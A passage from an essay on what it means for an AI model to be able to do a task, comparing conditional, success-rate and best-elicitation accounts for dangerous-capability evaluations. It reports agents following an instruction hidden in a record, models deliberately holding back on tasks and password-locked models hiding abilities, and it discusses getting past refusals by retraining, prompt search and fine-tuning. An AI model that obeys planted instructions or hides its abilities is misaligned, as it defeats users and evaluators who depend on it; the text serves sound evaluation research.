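Harding and Sharadin's reason for leaving the filter out of the model is weaker. They say that the boundary between a model and its surroundings is largely a matter of convention, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations. If every evaluator had to work through the same filter, that rule would make the filter part of the model, and the model would lose an ability that its weights still support. They can answer that the filter isn't fixed because developers test models without filters,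 but a model's abilities shouldn't depend on how other people choose to test it.

### Perfect refusal training

A trained refusal, unlike a filter, is not a background condition. Harding and Sharadin discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models to refuse. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that this usually leaves abilities in place. It involves little training compared with the training that came before, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model. A little further training can undo its effects, and clever prompts can get round them. So the model still succeeds if it tries, but it tries less often.

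They then consider training that works perfectly, so that the model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. They think we would want to say in this case that "tuning had removed the model's ability". Yet it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. They concede that this is a problem for their account, and recognise it as the one Chisholm and Lehrer raised about people who cannot form the intention to act.

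Harding and Sharadin add in a footnote that they aren't sure the conditional is definitely true or false in this case, because their notion of trying is so thin. Their way of identifying models gives another reason for doubt. They identify a model by its weights, and hold that further training produces a different model. A woman who shakes off a cult's influence is still the same woman, so we can imagine her trying to leave. But if no prompt gets an attempt out of these weights, then, leaving aside freak results of random sampling, there is no possible situation in which this model tries. On Stalnaker and Lewis's theory, a conditional with an impossible "if" part is true whatever follows. "If it tried, it would succeed" and "if it tried, it would fail" are then both true, and neither gives us any information about the model.

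Calling the refusal a mask, Harding and Sharadin's word for the filter, doesn't help. They take the term from the "new dispositionalists", philosophers who define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view shares some of the problems of the conditional account. A disposition to succeed when trying is no easier to make sense of in a model that cannot try.

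### Availability as likelihood

Harding and Sharadin suggest adopting Mandelkern and colleagues' revision of the conditional account, which makes ability depend on the actions available to the agent. For a program that produces text, they propose that an action is available to the degree that the program is likely to perform it. For a given prompt and set of background conditions, this likelihood is the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing the action. If a model starts scanning the target computer in 70% of runs and refuses in the other 30%, scanning is available to it to degree 0.7. An action that no string of text could perform, such as lifting a vase, is not available at all.

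This gives the verdict they wanted, that a perfectly trained model lacks the ability. The model has almost no chance of producing an attempt under any prompt, so no suitable action is available to it.

The repair also deals with two cases that caused trouble for the human version. Kittle's man with an unrecognised phobia is no longer a counterexample, because the likelihood depends on the phobia whether or not he knows about it. And if a model has to guess which of a hundred buttons wins a prize, each guess is unlikely, so the repaired account doesn't imply that the model can win.

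However, being unlikely to do something is different from being unable to do it. An honest cashier is extremely unlikely to steal from the till, but she could. Researchers who test models draw the same distinction between capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate people. It will probably do badly at some persuasion tasks because of its propensities, not a lack of skill. If ability depends on likelihood, this system counts as less able because it is less manipulative. Harding and Sharadin themselves recommend reporting how often a model tries as a separate figure, which is hard to reconcile with making that figure part of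 the definition of ability.

The conditional account's definition of ability requires only *some* set of background conditions, so the test is how likely the model is to try under the most favourable prompt. A model that refuses almost everyone but complies with one strangely worded prompt still has the ability. This partly answers the objection about blocked attempts, which then applies only to models that rarely try under any prompt.

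For language models, someone has to decide what probability counts as likely enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cut-offs, treating a task as effectively impossible for a model if the chance of a correct answer is close to zero, and as a stable capability if the chance is above a fixed minimum. Harding and Sharadin give no cut-off. Basing one on what an evaluator happens to see would be risky, because a model that attempts a task 2.3% of the time will still produce no attempts in 128 samples about one time in twenty. Someone who keeps asking that model will get an attempt after only 43 or 44 requests on average.

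A single probability of success also loses information that the original account preserved. Suppose one model attempts a task 10% of the time and succeeds whenever it does, while another always attempts it and succeeds 10% of the time. Both produce a correct answer in a tenth of their runs. The first is probably the greater worry, because anyone who gets around its refusals has a model that is fully competent at the task. Under the repaired account, evaluators can still distinguish the two models if they report the likelihood of an attempt separately from the success rate among attempts, but not if they combine them into one score.

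A milder form of Kittle's dilemma about human ability applies here. Once we require that the model is likely to try under some prompt, and that it succeeds when it tries, we are close to saying that under some prompt it often succeeds by aiming at the task. This is the simple definition Harding and Sharadin started from, except that it excludes coincidental successes. The test for trying is still useful for excluding them, but we no longer need to ask what a model would do in a situation it is never in.

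### When there are no attempts

Harding and Sharadin offer the repair only "if required". Without it, their definition does not cover cases where a model makes no attempts, including those produced by perfect refusal training.

Suppose step 4 discards every output. No outputs remain, so there are no failures, and "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is vacuously true on the usual logical reading. The model therefore counts as having the ability. UNIFORM, whose random output is never directed at anything, would have every ability. Ordinary models would too, since the definition requires only one set of conditions in which the conditional holds. The prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57" would be enough, because a model that obeys it attempts only to output 57.

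Harding and Sharadin plainly don't intend this, so we might read step 5 as requiring at least some attempts. But under the last part of that step, the evaluator concludes that the model lacks the ability if no set of conditions shows reliable success. An evaluator who can't remove a filter will then judge a capable model incapable. The reasonable conclusion would be that the test was inconclusive, but the protocol as stated doesn't include that result.

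They say that the evidence improves as the model attempts more questions, and that we should be wary of claims about its ability when it attempts only a narrow range. This is good advice. If a model attempts 3 questions out of 100 and gets all 3 right, its success rate is 100%, but a model that succeeds only 37% of the time would also get three out of three about one time in twenty. The three questions may also be unusually easy or harmless. Eisner's 14 unblocked puzzles out of 600 raise the same worry. But putting less weight on a small number of attempts doesn't settle what we should conclude when the model makes none.

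For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest redefining success in terms of the model's internal states. An evaluator might check whether the model, while processing a hacking exercise it is about to refuse, represents the target's weakness or carries out part of the necessary computation. This could distinguish a model that can solve the exercise from one that can't. The check requires access to the weights, and it can't be done through a deployed system whose input filter stops the prompt from reaching the model.

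It is also unclear what the internal evidence would show. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model can add if it contains any circuit (a connected part of the network) that could perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. On this view, a perfectly trained model keeps its old ability if the training left the circuit intact, whereas the availability repair implies that the ability is gone. Harding and Sharadin's two suggestions for models that never try can therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the same model, and they don't say which should take priority.

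Evaluators can sometimes get evidence from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, even if it never produces a usable one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a test of whether base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, can track another person's false belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. This method works when there are a few short answers to compare. It would provide much less evidence about a hacking exercise that takes a long series of commands, because a model could assign the correct flag a high probability without being able to find it.

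Voudouris and colleagues define a capability by how the chance of success changes as a task becomes more demanding, and treat what a system is disposed to attempt as a propensity. If a model never shows a dangerous ability under any test that is ethical to run, they propose testing it on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. For hacking, evaluators might vary the number of steps in ordinary debugging problems and see where the model starts to fail.

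The method produces an estimate where Harding and Sharadin's protocol produces none, but it assumes that the harmless and dangerous tasks are difficult for the same reasons, which Voudouris and colleagues describe as the main scientific challenge. It would give the same estimate for two models that are equally good at debugging, even if only one of them had learned how a particular kind of attack works. The method is therefore more informative for dangerous tasks that mainly require general reasoning than for those that depend on specialised knowledge.

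Other researchers have so far used Harding and Sharadin's groundwork more than their conditional. Voudouris and colleagues cite them for the rule that an evaluator must say exactly which system a result is about. Carro and colleagues adopt their way of identifying a model and its background conditions, and their description of prompts as templates. The main elements of Carro and colleagues' own framework include the task, inputs, scoring and statistics, but not a step for deciding whether an output was an attempt. An evaluator could fill in every part of the framework and still count refusals as failures.

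### The verdict on the four test cases

The conditional account is right about a model behind a perfect filter. It implies that the model can solve the exercise but the deployed system can't. Someone has to test the model without the filter to find this out.

The conditional account gives no settled answer on whether the model trained never to attempt the task is able to solve it. The model is able under the definition as stated, if the conditional has a definite truth value. It is unable under the definition with the availability repair, which is the answer Harding and Sharadin prefer. That answer is reasonable for someone who can only send prompts to the model, but dangerous for a developer who has to protect the weights from theft. A thief could train the refusals away, and the resulting model would count as a new one only by Harding and Sharadin's convention.

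When a tool is missing, the agent's commands are clearly attempts, so step 4 does not exclude its failures, and they count against it in those conditions. But the evaluator can install the program and run the exercise again, and if the agent then succeeds, that is enough for it to count as having the ability. A grader that rejects a flag over a stray space needs a different correction, because the grader is part of the definition of success, which Harding and Sharadin hold fixed while the background conditions vary. In a real example they mention, GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task because it had started to format its answers differently. On their account, the evaluator should replace such a grader because it measures the wrong thing, and the model in the test case can solve the exercise.

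The model that never learned the task makes full attempts and fails under every set of conditions, so under the account it correctly counts as unable to do the task. This depends on the model being capable enough to make a recognisable attempt. A weaker model might respond to every exercise with the same useless command, or with commands unrelated to the target. Those outputs would fail the behavioural test, and step 4 would discard them along with the refusals, leaving no failures to count as evidence that the weaker model can't do the task.

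## Ability as a rate of success across relevant situations

The conditional account gives no usable answer when a model never attempts a task, because "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is true of anything that never tries. Jaster avoids this problem with her success view, on which an agent can do something if and only if it succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations where it intends to do it.

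Suppose we want to know whether a golfer can hole a short putt. We decide which facts about her to hold fixed, such as her training and her build, and let the rest vary, including the wind and the state of the grass. The relevant situations are those that share the fixed facts. We then consider only the ones in which she intends to hole the putt. If the ball goes in often enough in those situations, she has the ability.

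Jaster calls the resulting fraction the modal success rate, where "modal" means that it covers possible situations as well as actual ones. A track record covers only the occasions on which somebody actually intended to do the thing. It is evidence about the modal success rate but can differ from it. A good golfer may have an unlucky season, and someone who has never had a reason to light a match may still be able to light one. A benchmark score is a track record in this sense, and the capability that an evaluator infers from it is closer to a modal success rate.

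The definition combines the conditional account's link between intending and doing with an idea from linguistics, that "can" always concerns a limited set of possible situations, which changes with the conversation. Many linguists hold that a single success in that set makes a "can" sentence true, but Jaster thinks one is too few, since even a hopeless darts player hits the bull's eye in some possible situation. She counts only situations in which the person intends to perform the act, because counting singing among all the relevant situations would make a man who sings all day a better singer than his equally skilled sister who rarely bothers. Evaluators separate capabilities from propensities for much the same reason.

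### Masks and missing intentions

A cramp stops a good swimmer from swimming today, and the conditional account wrongly implies that she can't swim. The success view also counts situations in which she has no cramp. She fails in the few relevant situations where she has one but swims in nearly all the others, so her success rate is high. The actual situation has no more weight than any other. A golfer who misses an easy putt in perfect conditions also keeps her ability, because one miss hardly changes her rate.

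The view also handles the dart players who were a problem for the "nothing interferes" repair. If the ten kinds of condition are equally common, the two players who hit the bull's eye in seven of them both have a success rate of 70%, and so the same degree of ability. The third player, who succeeds in only four, has a rate of 40%.

The calculation is different for impeded intentions. If we hold a patient's coma fixed, she intends to raise her arm in none of the relevant situations. Her success rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined and so can't be high enough for her to have the ability. Treating the rate as zero wouldn't make it high enough either. The brainwashed cult member lacks the ability for the same reason. An agent therefore has an ability only if she has the intention in at least one relevant situation, which Jaster calls the existential requirement. This follows from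 Jaster's definition, so she doesn't have to add it as an extra condition.

If we don't hold the coma fixed, the patient is awake in many of the relevant situations, and she raises her arm in most of the situations where she intends to. In that sense, she can still raise it. When we first considered the case, it seemed right to say both that she can and that she can't. On the success view, these answers don't conflict, because they concern different sets of situations.

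Defenders of the conditional account can add a similar requirement. In 1999 Christopher Peacocke proposed that the situation in which the agent tries must also be close, meaning that we can't reasonably rely on it not happening. This suits safety questions rather well, since a regulator told that a model never attempts a task will want to know whether anyone can rely on that. But Peacocke still keeps the original conditional, so the swimmer with a cramp remains a problem.

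### Abilities that involve no intention

People hear, sweat and digest without intending to. For abilities of this kind, Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger, something to which the behaviour would be a successful response. Someone can hear if she hears in a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations with a sound. The existential requirement applies here too, so nobody can read an advertisement here and now if there is none in sight.

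Whether a response is a success depends on its purpose. A healthy heart has the ability to pump blood, but it would be bizarre to say that a diseased one has the ability to fail. The purpose can come from biology or from a designer, so even a toaster can have the ability to toast bread. Evaluators can therefore use the trigger version for language models without deciding whether a model has intentions, which makes it attractive. The trigger is a prompt that sets a task, and a success is an output that completes it.

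The two versions can give very different rates. Suppose that in the earlier example of 100 tasks, the model itself had refused the 40 that the filter blocked. The trigger version counts refusals as failures, as ordinary scoring does, and gives 48%. If an attempt stands in for the intention, the intention version excludes refusals, as Harding and Sharadin's protocol does, and gives 80%. For a model that refuses everything, the trigger version gives zero and the intention version gives an undefined rate. Neither is high enough to count as ability, so the choice of version matters mainly for models that refuse some of the time.

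The evaluator also has to specify whose goal defines success. A developer who trained a model to refuse will count refusing the same prompt as a success, and by that standard the success rate measures the model's ability to decline. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the relevant goal is that of the person who would misuse the model.

Jaster's account includes people who can do something only while aiming at something else. In one of her examples, a man sings in tune when he simply sings, but strains and goes off key when he intends to sing in tune. He can't sing in tune on request, but he can in a weaker sense, because some other intention leads to it often enough. Similarly, a model might decline to write an attack but produce the same code when asked to demonstrate a bug, and this weaker ability is enough for someone who wants the attack.

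### Degrees of ability, and what we hold fixed

The conditional account doesn't easily explain how one person can be better than another at something both can do. Jaster describes two weather forecasters, one whose method works for 99% of weather patterns and one whose method works for 55%. On a day when both methods would give the right forecast, each would succeed if he tried, so they are equally able under the conditional account, even though their success rates differ.

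The quality of a performance can matter as well as its frequency. Jaster offers a toy formula for combining them:

success rate = (m × R) + (n × A)

R is reliability, the share of relevant situations in which the agent does the thing at all. A is the average quality of her performances from 0 to 1, counting each situation in which she doesn't do it as 0. The weights m and n reflect how much we care about each. Suppose one coding agent finishes ten programs out of ten at quality 0.5, and another finishes six out of ten at quality 1. The first has R = 1 and A = 0.5, while the second has 0.6 for both. If we give each part a weight of one half, the first agent scores 0.75 and the second 0.6. If only quality matters, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.6. The average isn't always the right measure of quality. We may judge a pianist by her best performance, and an emergency doctor by how rarely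 things go badly wrong.

The facts we hold fixed determine whether an ability is general or specific. If we hold fixed only the strength, balance and training of a gymnast with a broken arm, she does a handstand in most of the situations in which she intends to, so she has the general ability. If we also hold the broken arm fixed, she fails, so she lacks the specific ability. There are many grades in between, and Jaster thinks none of them is more truly the meaning of "can" than the others.

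We rarely hold every fact fixed when we say what someone could have done. If we did, only the actual situation would count, and an agent would have the ability only if she actually intended to act and succeeded. A vegetarian could have eaten the meat in front of her, although she didn't want to. Jaster thinks we usually don't hold motives fixed when we ask what somebody could have done on a given occasion.

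For general abilities, we hold fixed features that stay the same across many changes of circumstance. These are mostly features of the agent, though someone's ability to impress John depends a good deal on John. Jaster allows us to hold motives fixed or let them vary. When we ask whether a woman has the general ability to shoot a rabbit, we may hold fixed her moral objection to shooting animals, or we may let it vary and consider only her aim. Similarly, we may hold the effects of a model's refusal training fixed or let them vary.

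### The verdicts on the four test cases

Jaster imagines a world whose atmosphere absorbs every sound before it reaches an ear. People there can't hear if we take the atmosphere into account, but they can if we consider only their ears. A model behind a perfect input filter is in the same position. If we hold the filter fixed, the model lacks the ability to solve the exercise, because no prompt about it reaches the model. If we let the filter vary, the model has the ability, because it solves the exercise in most of the situations in which the prompt arrives.

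The model trained never to attempt the task is like the woman with the rabbit. If we hold all its weights fixed, it can't solve the exercise, because it makes no attempt in any relevant situation. It can if we hold fixed what it has learned about hacking and let the refusal vary, but Harding and Sharadin's convention that changing the weights makes a different model seems to rule this out. Someone who accepts the convention has to ask instead whether the models that a little retraining would produce can solve the exercise.

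An agent that lacks a program it needs will fail every time if we hold its tools fixed, but succeed if we let them vary. We don't have to make that choice for the grading fault, because the agent completed the task by finding the flag, whatever the grader recorded.

The model that never learned the task makes full attempts and fails under every choice of relevant situations that leaves its knowledge unchanged. The success view also gives the right answer for the weaker model whose useless commands don't count as attempts. That model had no failures under the conditional account, but on the success view it lacks the ability because it never makes an attempt and so never succeeds.

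In the table, "yes" means that the model can solve the exercise.

| What we hold fixed | Perfect filter | Trained refusal | Missing tool | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole product, with its filter and tools as they are | no | no | no | no |
| All the weights, with the filter off and every tool installed | yes | no | yes | no |
| What the weights have learned, apart from any refusal | yes | yes | yes | no |

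### Solving the problem or moving it

Three of the four verdicts depend on the row, and the definition doesn't tell us which row to use. A sceptic can fairly say that the success view has only moved the problem. We wanted to know whether a model that never attempts a task is able to do it. On the success view, it is able if situations without the refusal are relevant, but whether they are relevant seems hardly easier to settle. Leaving that choice open also invites abuse, because a company that wants light precautions can count only situations with the filter on, a critic can count only those with it off, and both will be saying something true.

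It would be worse to count as relevant only the situations in which nothing stops the model from succeeding. Every model would then have a success rate of 100%, including one that never learned the task. The "nothing interferes" repair became trivial in the same way. To avoid this, we have to choose which facts to hold fixed without looking at how the model performs.

The best defence of the success view is that the reason for asking what a model can do determines which situations are relevant. People ask because they have a decision to make, and each decision exposes them to some situations and not others.

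A company that wants to know what customers will get from its product should use the first row of the table, holding the filter, the refusals and the tools fixed while varying the customers and their wording. A company deciding how heavily to guard the weights should consider what a thief could do with them. The last row applies here, because the thief has no filter to get past and can train the refusals away. A company that plans to relax its model's refusals next year, or to let customers train the model further, should look at the situations that would follow that change, which may remove some refusals and leave others.

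None of these choices depends on a test result, so the circularity doesn't return. People can also use evidence to argue about them. For example, an outsider can ask whether the filter covers every customer, or how hard it would be to steal the weights.

Retraining is the difficult case because, with enough time and data, a thief could teach hacking to the model that never learned it, and the last column of the table would then change to "yes" as well. Jaster distinguishes an ability that someone would have under some condition ("If the weather were hot, Fred would be able to run a marathon") from one that he already has ("Fred can run a marathon even in hot weather"). Similarly, the untaught model would gain an ability through retraining, whereas the refusing model already has the ability and would only stop refusing to use it. We can keep the two apart by allowing only retraining that removes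 refusals without teaching the task, such as practice at complying with harmless requests, though one round of training may do some of both. A company worried about theft may not mind if the two are hard to separate, since it mostly needs to know how much work the thief would have left to do.

The defence works, but it means that "Can this model do it?" no longer has a single answer. A report that answers the question is incomplete unless it names the facts held fixed. For example, others can check and apply the claim that "with these weights, no filter and a working set of tools, the model solves the exercise in 80% of attempts".

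Even with a clear purpose, an evaluator can be wrong about which situations will arise. To measure how much this matters, Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks from a simulated world of nine apps and added up to four everyday hazards to each, without changing the correct result. In one hazard, an acquaintance asks for something other than what the user wanted. In another, an action such as a payment returns an error that doesn't show whether it went through, so an agent that retries may pay twice. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth place to first.

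Both sets of figures are success rates, and someone who plans to give an agent access to a real inbox should care more about the lower ones. But some of the lost tasks may not be failed attempts. When Lia and Dipta planted only the acquaintance's message, agents that read it went along with it and reported success about half the time. The best explanation of such a run may be that the agent was pursuing the acquaintance's goal. If so, the intention version excludes the run, while the trigger version counts it as a failure, as a user who ends up with the wrong password would prefer.

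The same experiment shows why the trigger has to be present. One hazard was an instruction, hidden in a record, to take some unrelated action. With all the hazards in place, agents followed the instruction in 10.2% of runs on average. But in many runs they never read the record, so those runs don't show that they can resist the instruction. Among the runs in which they did read it, the rate was 19.5%.

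### What proportion is sufficient

For Jaster, the success rate required for an ability depends on the context. We usually wouldn't say that a darts player who hits the bull's eye once in a hundred throws has the ability to do so, but in some contexts we would.

For a dangerous task, a success rate of one in a hundred may be high enough to matter. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. As a rule of thumb, the number of attempts needed to reach 95% is three divided by the chance of success per attempt, so a chance of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 attempts. A person might need years to make that many serious attempts at a hard task, but someone with enough computing power can run many copies of a model at once.

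A low success rate is useful to an attacker only if she can fail repeatedly without serious consequences and can recognise a success. A hacking exercise meets both conditions, because the target is a practice machine and the flag is easy to check. A real break-in may not meet the first, if a failed attempt sets off an alarm. For the second, 300 recipes for a nerve agent would not help a novice much if only three were right and she couldn't tell which.

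The same arithmetic can make a high success rate insufficient for useful work. An agent that pays each bill correctly 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance of paying 300 bills without a mistake. Both the relevant situations and the required success rate therefore depend on the purpose of the question, and a model that is too unreliable to use for work can still succeed often enough to be dangerous.

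### Success across tasks and across attempts

The calculation for 300 attempts assumes that every attempt at the task has the same 1% chance of success. A benchmark score of 1% doesn't establish this, because the model may have a 1% chance on each of 100 tasks, or it may always solve one task and never solve the other 99. In the second case, repeated attempts at any of the 99 will fail. If the relevant situations vary both the task and the attempt, the success rate is the same in both cases. We therefore need to separate the ability to solve a particular task, measured across attempts, from the ability to solve tasks of that kind, measured across tasks.

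Lia and Dipta do this by running 13 of their models four times on every task. They record the share of tasks that a model solves every time and the share that it solves at least once. They illustrate the difference with two models and ten imaginary tasks. One model solves six tasks on all four attempts and never solves the other four. The other solves six tasks on three attempts out of four, solves three tasks on two out of four, and never solves the last one. Both models succeed in 24 of 40 runs, a pass rate of 60%. For the first model, both shares are also 60%. The second solves none of the tasks every time but 90% of them at least once.

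A common measure called pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solved a task on c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Suppose two of four attempts succeeded, and we want the estimate for two attempts. There are six ways to choose two attempts from the four, and only one of them picks both failures, so the estimate is 5/6. Averaging over the tasks gives the model's score.

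With all the hazards in place, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 29.5% of its runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, four attempts would have solved about 75% of the tasks at least once. They solved only 44.0%, because its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, a much weaker model, had a similar pass rate of 33.1% in the world without hazards, but four attempts solved 64.9% of the tasks. Retrying therefore helped Qwen much more, even though the two models had similar success rates on a single attempt.

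Lia and Dipta say that a model has lost a capability when it no longer solves a task in any of four attempts. This standard is reasonable for everyday chores, where few users will try a fifth time. For a dangerous task, the conclusion would be premature, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all four 96% of the time.

### Objections to the success view

The philosopher David Heering questions the close link between ability and success. He argues that when someone spills the water she is pouring, we can make sense of the mistake only as a poor exercise of her ability to pour, so people exercise abilities even when they fail. This is compatible with Jaster's definition, which is about having an ability and allows for failures, but it suggests that evaluators lose information if they count only successes. An agent that finds the target's weakness and writes a working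 attack but mistypes the address has shown more ability than one that explored aimlessly, yet both score zero if neither gets the flag.

*Are Abilities Dispositions?* argues that a related conception of ability doesn't fit practical abilities. Ernest Sosa and John Greco use this conception to explain knowledge as true belief that a person owes to her abilities. Jaster regards Greco's account as a less detailed version of her own, so the criticism may also apply to hers. If it does, the success view may be safer for tests of what a model knows than for tests of what an agent can do.

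A more specific problem is that a single situation can satisfy the existential requirement. Someone with a mild phobia, who occasionally manages to touch a spider in therapy, is better at touching spiders than someone with a severe phobia, who never brings herself to do it. The person with the mild phobia is still worse at it than someone without a phobia, but she succeeds whenever she intends to touch a spider, so her success rate is as high as anyone's. Likewise, a model that attempted a task in only one of a million relevant situations, and succeeded that once, would have a rate of 100%.

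Jaster accepts that the requirement is only a minimum and that the ability to intend comes in degrees. She would explain this ability with the trigger version, which avoids a regress because intending is not an action. She leaves open what the trigger is, but is inclined to say that it is an overriding reason to form the intention. This improves on treating the ability as likelihood, because an honest cashier almost never intends to steal but might well form that intention if stealing were the only way to save a life. She therefore counts as able to intend to steal.

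The proposal has trouble with choices that don't matter. A shopper in front of two identical tins has no overriding reason to take the left one. If the tins stay the same in every relevant situation, none of those situations contains the trigger, so the proposal implies that she is unable to intend to take the left tin, which seems false. A clear instruction to do the task would be a more workable trigger for language models. An evaluator could then report how often the instruction leads to an attempt and how often an attempt succeeds. With both rates reported, the model that tries once in a million would no longer look fully able.

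Jaster also raises a mathematical difficulty. A golfer's hair length can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many relevant situations in which she intends to hole the putt, and infinitely many in which she holes it. Dividing one infinity by the other gives no sensible proportion. Jaster proposes measuring regions of possible situations instead of counting their members, just as we can compare the areas of two fields although each contains infinitely many points. John Bigelow argued in 1976 that degrees of similarity between possible worlds could supply the distances for such a measure. Jaster leaves finding the right measure of similarity to later work. If that proved impossible, she would use probabilities.

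A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on the length of its prompts, so there are only finitely many prompts. But we still can't count each one equally, because nearly all of them are gibberish and hardly any model would count as able to do anything. We have to give some prompts more weight than others. For ordinary use, we can weight them by how often customers would send them.

That weighting fails for an attacker, who searches for a prompt that works and then reuses it. If one wording in a billion gets past a model's refusals, it has almost no weight among the prompts that customers send. But once somebody publishes it, every attacker can start from it, and the success rate that matters is the rate with that wording. An evaluator has to find the wording before measuring that rate.

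## Capability as the best performance that can be elicited

Many evaluators hold that a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some set of conditions, so a test should look for the best conditions, including the best wording of the prompt. Harding and Sharadin attribute this simple definition to most machine learning researchers, before adding their own requirement about trying. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give a version that covers only prompts. A model exhibits a capability if it answers a representative set of questions well. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the skill. In a test of French vocabulary, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French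 dictionary is not.

Jaster's success view is based on a proportion across all the relevant situations, whereas this view is based only on performance under the most favourable conditions. Suppose a model solves an exercise 2% of the time with each of a thousand prompts and 80% of the time with one other prompt. If the prompts count equally, its success rate across them is about 2%, but an evaluator who wants the best performance reports 80%.

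If s(B) is the model's success rate under conditions B, its capability is the highest value of s(B) under any conditions. Evaluators can try only some conditions, so the best rate they find is at most the true maximum, apart from chance variation. Even after many bad results, a prompt that nobody has tried might still work. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability "hidden" from someone if that person doesn't know any prompt that elicits it.

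### Why safety decisions need the best case

While a company choosing a model for office work mostly cares about typical performance, a regulator asked to allow lighter precautions needs an upper limit on what anyone will get out of the model. Average performance on ordinary prompts doesn't provide that limit, because an attacker will reuse whichever prompt works best. The gap between typical and best performance can be large. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

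*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) stresses that evaluations give only lower bounds on capability, and that nobody can be certain how far beyond those bounds protective measures need to go. But *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound.

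Both can be right, because the bounds concern different quantities. The evaluators' best result is a lower bound on what a perfect searcher could get the model to do. It is an upper bound on what a particular attacker will achieve, provided the evaluators search at least as well as the attacker. Redwood Research gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and are probably more skilled individually. If the team can't get a dangerous result, the terrorists probably can't either.

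This comparison of labour and skill works only while both sides have the same methods. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can apply next year's methods to them, and Redwood Research doubts that any test team could stand in for the whole machine learning research community. A developer that keeps its weights secure can rerun the tests as methods improve and respond to the results, but published weights can't be taken back, so their developer has to forecast the improvements before release.

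Some proposals try to allow for inadequate elicitation. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends setting danger thresholds with a safety buffer, in case a laboratory has failed to bring out everything its model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including that elicitation was adequate. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. The reliability of a buffer depends on an estimate of how much the evaluators missed, which requires some evidence about how well their methods work.

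### What each method can remove

Evaluators usually begin with the prompt. They can explain the task more clearly, add worked examples, or tell the model to break the problem into parts. This deals with misunderstandings and some refusals. The International Network's guidance says an evaluator looking for the upper limit may need to adjust prompts between runs to reduce refusals. The evaluator should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. Like Harding and Sharadin, the guidance allows different prompts for different models, but it requires the same scoring.

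Choosing the best of many prompts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the model answers half of all questions correctly with any of 20 prompts. If we try each prompt on 25 questions and the results are independent, the best prompt will score close to 70% on average, by luck. We can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

UK AISI's list of tools includes a command line, a Python interpreter, internet access and a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated rounds of acting and revising. UK AISI also describes set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. If an agent fails because a program is missing, adding that program removes the obstacle. A tool can also let a model do something it could not do alone, as a calculator does for someone who is bad at long division.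 The result then describes the model and the tool together, which is still relevant to misuse if an attacker can get the same tool.

Repeated sampling helps when a model sometimes refuses or makes careless mistakes. It doesn't improve any single attempt, and it doesn't help if the model always refuses.

A developer can also test a helpful-only version of the model, which it has trained to follow requests without refusing. Redwood Research thinks this training will usually remove a general aversion to harmful tasks if it includes some of them, because the aversion would show up and the developer would train against it. A reluctance limited to a few tasks is harder to remove. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is one of the five for testing, the reluctance won't show up during training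 and the developer won't train against it.

The most powerful method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations of good work. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Either can change the weights that produce refusals, so fine-tuning can in principle remove a refusal that no prompt can overcome.

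Demonstrations can also hold a model back if it would do better working differently from the people it imitates. Redwood Research mentions RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to work like the experts might do worse.

None of these methods, even fine-tuning, removes an external filter, so the developer has to switch it off or give the evaluator the model's weights to run elsewhere. A faulty grader also needs a separate fix.

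### Abilities hidden on purpose

When a new prompt raises a score from 40% to 60%, we still don't know whether the model could have reached 90%. Researchers who want to measure how well elicitation works therefore need models with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by "password-locking" them, which means training each model to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They measured the hidden ability by the model's score with the password, then tried to recover that ability without it.

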